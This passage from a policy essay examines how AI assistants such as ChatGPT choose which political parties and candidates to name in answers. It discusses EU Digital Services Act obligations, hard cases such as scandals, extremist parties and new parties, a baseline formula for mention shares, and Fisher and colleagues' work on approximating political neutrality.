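It is less clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and that the status of those answers is unsettled. They think OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Such an assessment would address one of the main causes of uneven mentions, at least when ChatGPT searches.

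The act sets no standard for mention shares. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) comes closest, with a sentence recommending that companies show that their content moderation does not "affect the equality of candidates". Moderation means dealing with illegal or forbidden content, so the recommendation doesn't obviously cover which names an AI system includes in an answer. The guidelines also recommend that AI systems draw on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, which would help them give full lists of candidates.

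Stefan Schmid and Adrian Kuenzler conclude that EU law deals with this kind of bias only as a by-product of other aims, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *AI Can Sway Voter Behavior* (2026). That seems right for mentions. The act may be more useful as a source of data, because it gives approved researchers a right to request information from OpenAI. If they could learn how often users ask about each issue, they could calculate a relevance baseline.

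### Hard cases

Giving every party an equal share of mentions works badly when a user asks about an issue that one party dominates. An answer about flood defences, for example, would have to include parties that have no flood policy. Choosing parties by relevance works better if the assistant applies the same test to all of them, such as naming each party with a published position. The Green List would still come up most often across many answers, but the Civic Union would appear whenever it had published a position on the issue. However, parties with better websites would pass this test more easily.

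A scandal raises a politician's mention rate for reasons that have little to do with support. If the mayor is on trial, an assistant that limited mentions of the mayor to match the mayor's share in the polls would withhold something voters need to know. In such cases, it is best for assistants to answer by the public-interest standard and for auditors to follow the French practice of not counting hostile coverage towards a candidate's share.

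Votes and polls give no reason to leave out an extremist party, and a voter who sees the party on the ballot will want to know what it is. In Germany, only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, and until it does, public authorities can't deny the party equal treatment because of its views. A private company has more freedom, but it can report a party's record of violence or racism without naming the party less often. Even critical attention may help such parties, though, and the evidence from UKIP doesn't rule that out.

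A new party has no past votes, so a baseline of past results alone would keep it invisible. One remedy is to mix the standards:

$$b_i = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)v_i$$

where *n* is the number of parties, $v_i$ is the party's share of past seats or votes, and λ is the weight on equality. With λ at 0.25 and the seat shares above, E's baseline rises from zero to 5% and A's falls from 35% to 31%. E's ratio is then 0.67 and A's 1.28. The floor also gives parties an incentive to split, just as equal shares do, so it needs some condition for entry, such as a place on the ballot.

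In a race with 20 candidates, an assistant that picked five at random would treat them all equally on average, but three out of four voters who asked once would not see a given candidate. A list weighted by polls would leave out the same people every time. Naming all 20 with their parties takes perhaps 80 words, which is short enough for an answer to "Who is running?" The British two-tier approach fits well here, with the assistant giving the full list first, then saying more about the candidates with significant support and offering details of any other.

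A user who states a preference gives the assistant a reason to be selective. Someone who asks which parties would cut council tax shouldn't have to read about those that would raise it. To be fair to the parties, the assistant should treat opposite preferences the same way, so if a user who wants lower taxes hears about every party that agrees with them, a user who wants higher taxes should too. Selectivity is less justified when the assistant infers a preference from earlier conversations, because the user hasn't asked for a narrower answer and may not notice that they got one.

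An assistant that names nobody meets the standard of equal mentions, since every candidate gets zero, but it leaves the mayor's advantage in place. A refusal that links to the official list of candidates would be much better than a refusal alone.

### Approximate neutrality

No standard handles all of these cases well. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers can approximate neutrality but can't fully achieve it.

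Their argument is partly philosophical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, so adopting it means taking a position. The political centre is a position too, and doing nothing favours whichever side is stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. The rest of the argument is technical. Models learn from text and human ratings that contain biases. Their answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a one-sided answer.

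They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to get closer to it. Each has a counterpart in choosing whom to mention.

| Technique | What it could mean for mentions | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Name nobody | Helps those voters already know |
| Avoidance | Explain how to vote instead | Leaves the question unanswered |
| Reasonable pluralism | Name every reasonable option | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
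| Output transparency | Label an incomplete list as incomplete | The omitted names are still missing |
| Uniform neutrality | Give all users the same names | The same names may be a skewed selection |
| Reflective neutrality | Match the names to the user's politics | Hides rivals the user might have considered |
| System transparency | Publish mention shares | Few voters will read them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Rely on assistants with different skews | Many voters will ask only one |

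Fisher and colleagues accept that every technique has drawbacks, but they rate refusal as fair while also arguing that inaction favours the stronger side. These two positions are hard to reconcile, and the second is more convincing for little-known candidates.

Fisher and colleagues' argument that neutrality is impossible is also weaker for mentions than for opinions. Developers can make an assistant match a stated baseline as closely as they like by counting mentions and correcting the difference. But people don't agree on the baseline, and better engineering won't change that. Fisher and colleagues note that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the justification for a rule doesn't depend on one view of the good life being superior. Listing every candidate arguably meets that test, because supporters of every party can accept the reason for it.

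A harder problem for the idea of approximation is that it depends on which shares count as neutral. The same change can be a complete success by one standard and a serious failure by another. If the assistant in the five-party example moved to equal shares, its distance from equality would fall from 0.30 to zero. But its distance from the seat shares would rise from 0.08 to 0.30, and its distance from news coverage would rise from 0.12 to 0.30.

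Fisher and colleagues also tested how models answer questions of political opinion. GPT-4o, for example, gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers 75% of the time on a small sample. Like the companies' own bias tests, this test measures the balance of viewpoints, not which names the models mention.

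Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that describes a model's biases along several dimensions instead of giving a single score. This would be easy to adapt to mentions. A label could show each party's share of mentions beside an equal share and its shares of past votes, poll support and news coverage, so that readers could apply whichever standard they find convincing. However, the label wouldn't remove the effect of a skew. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias.
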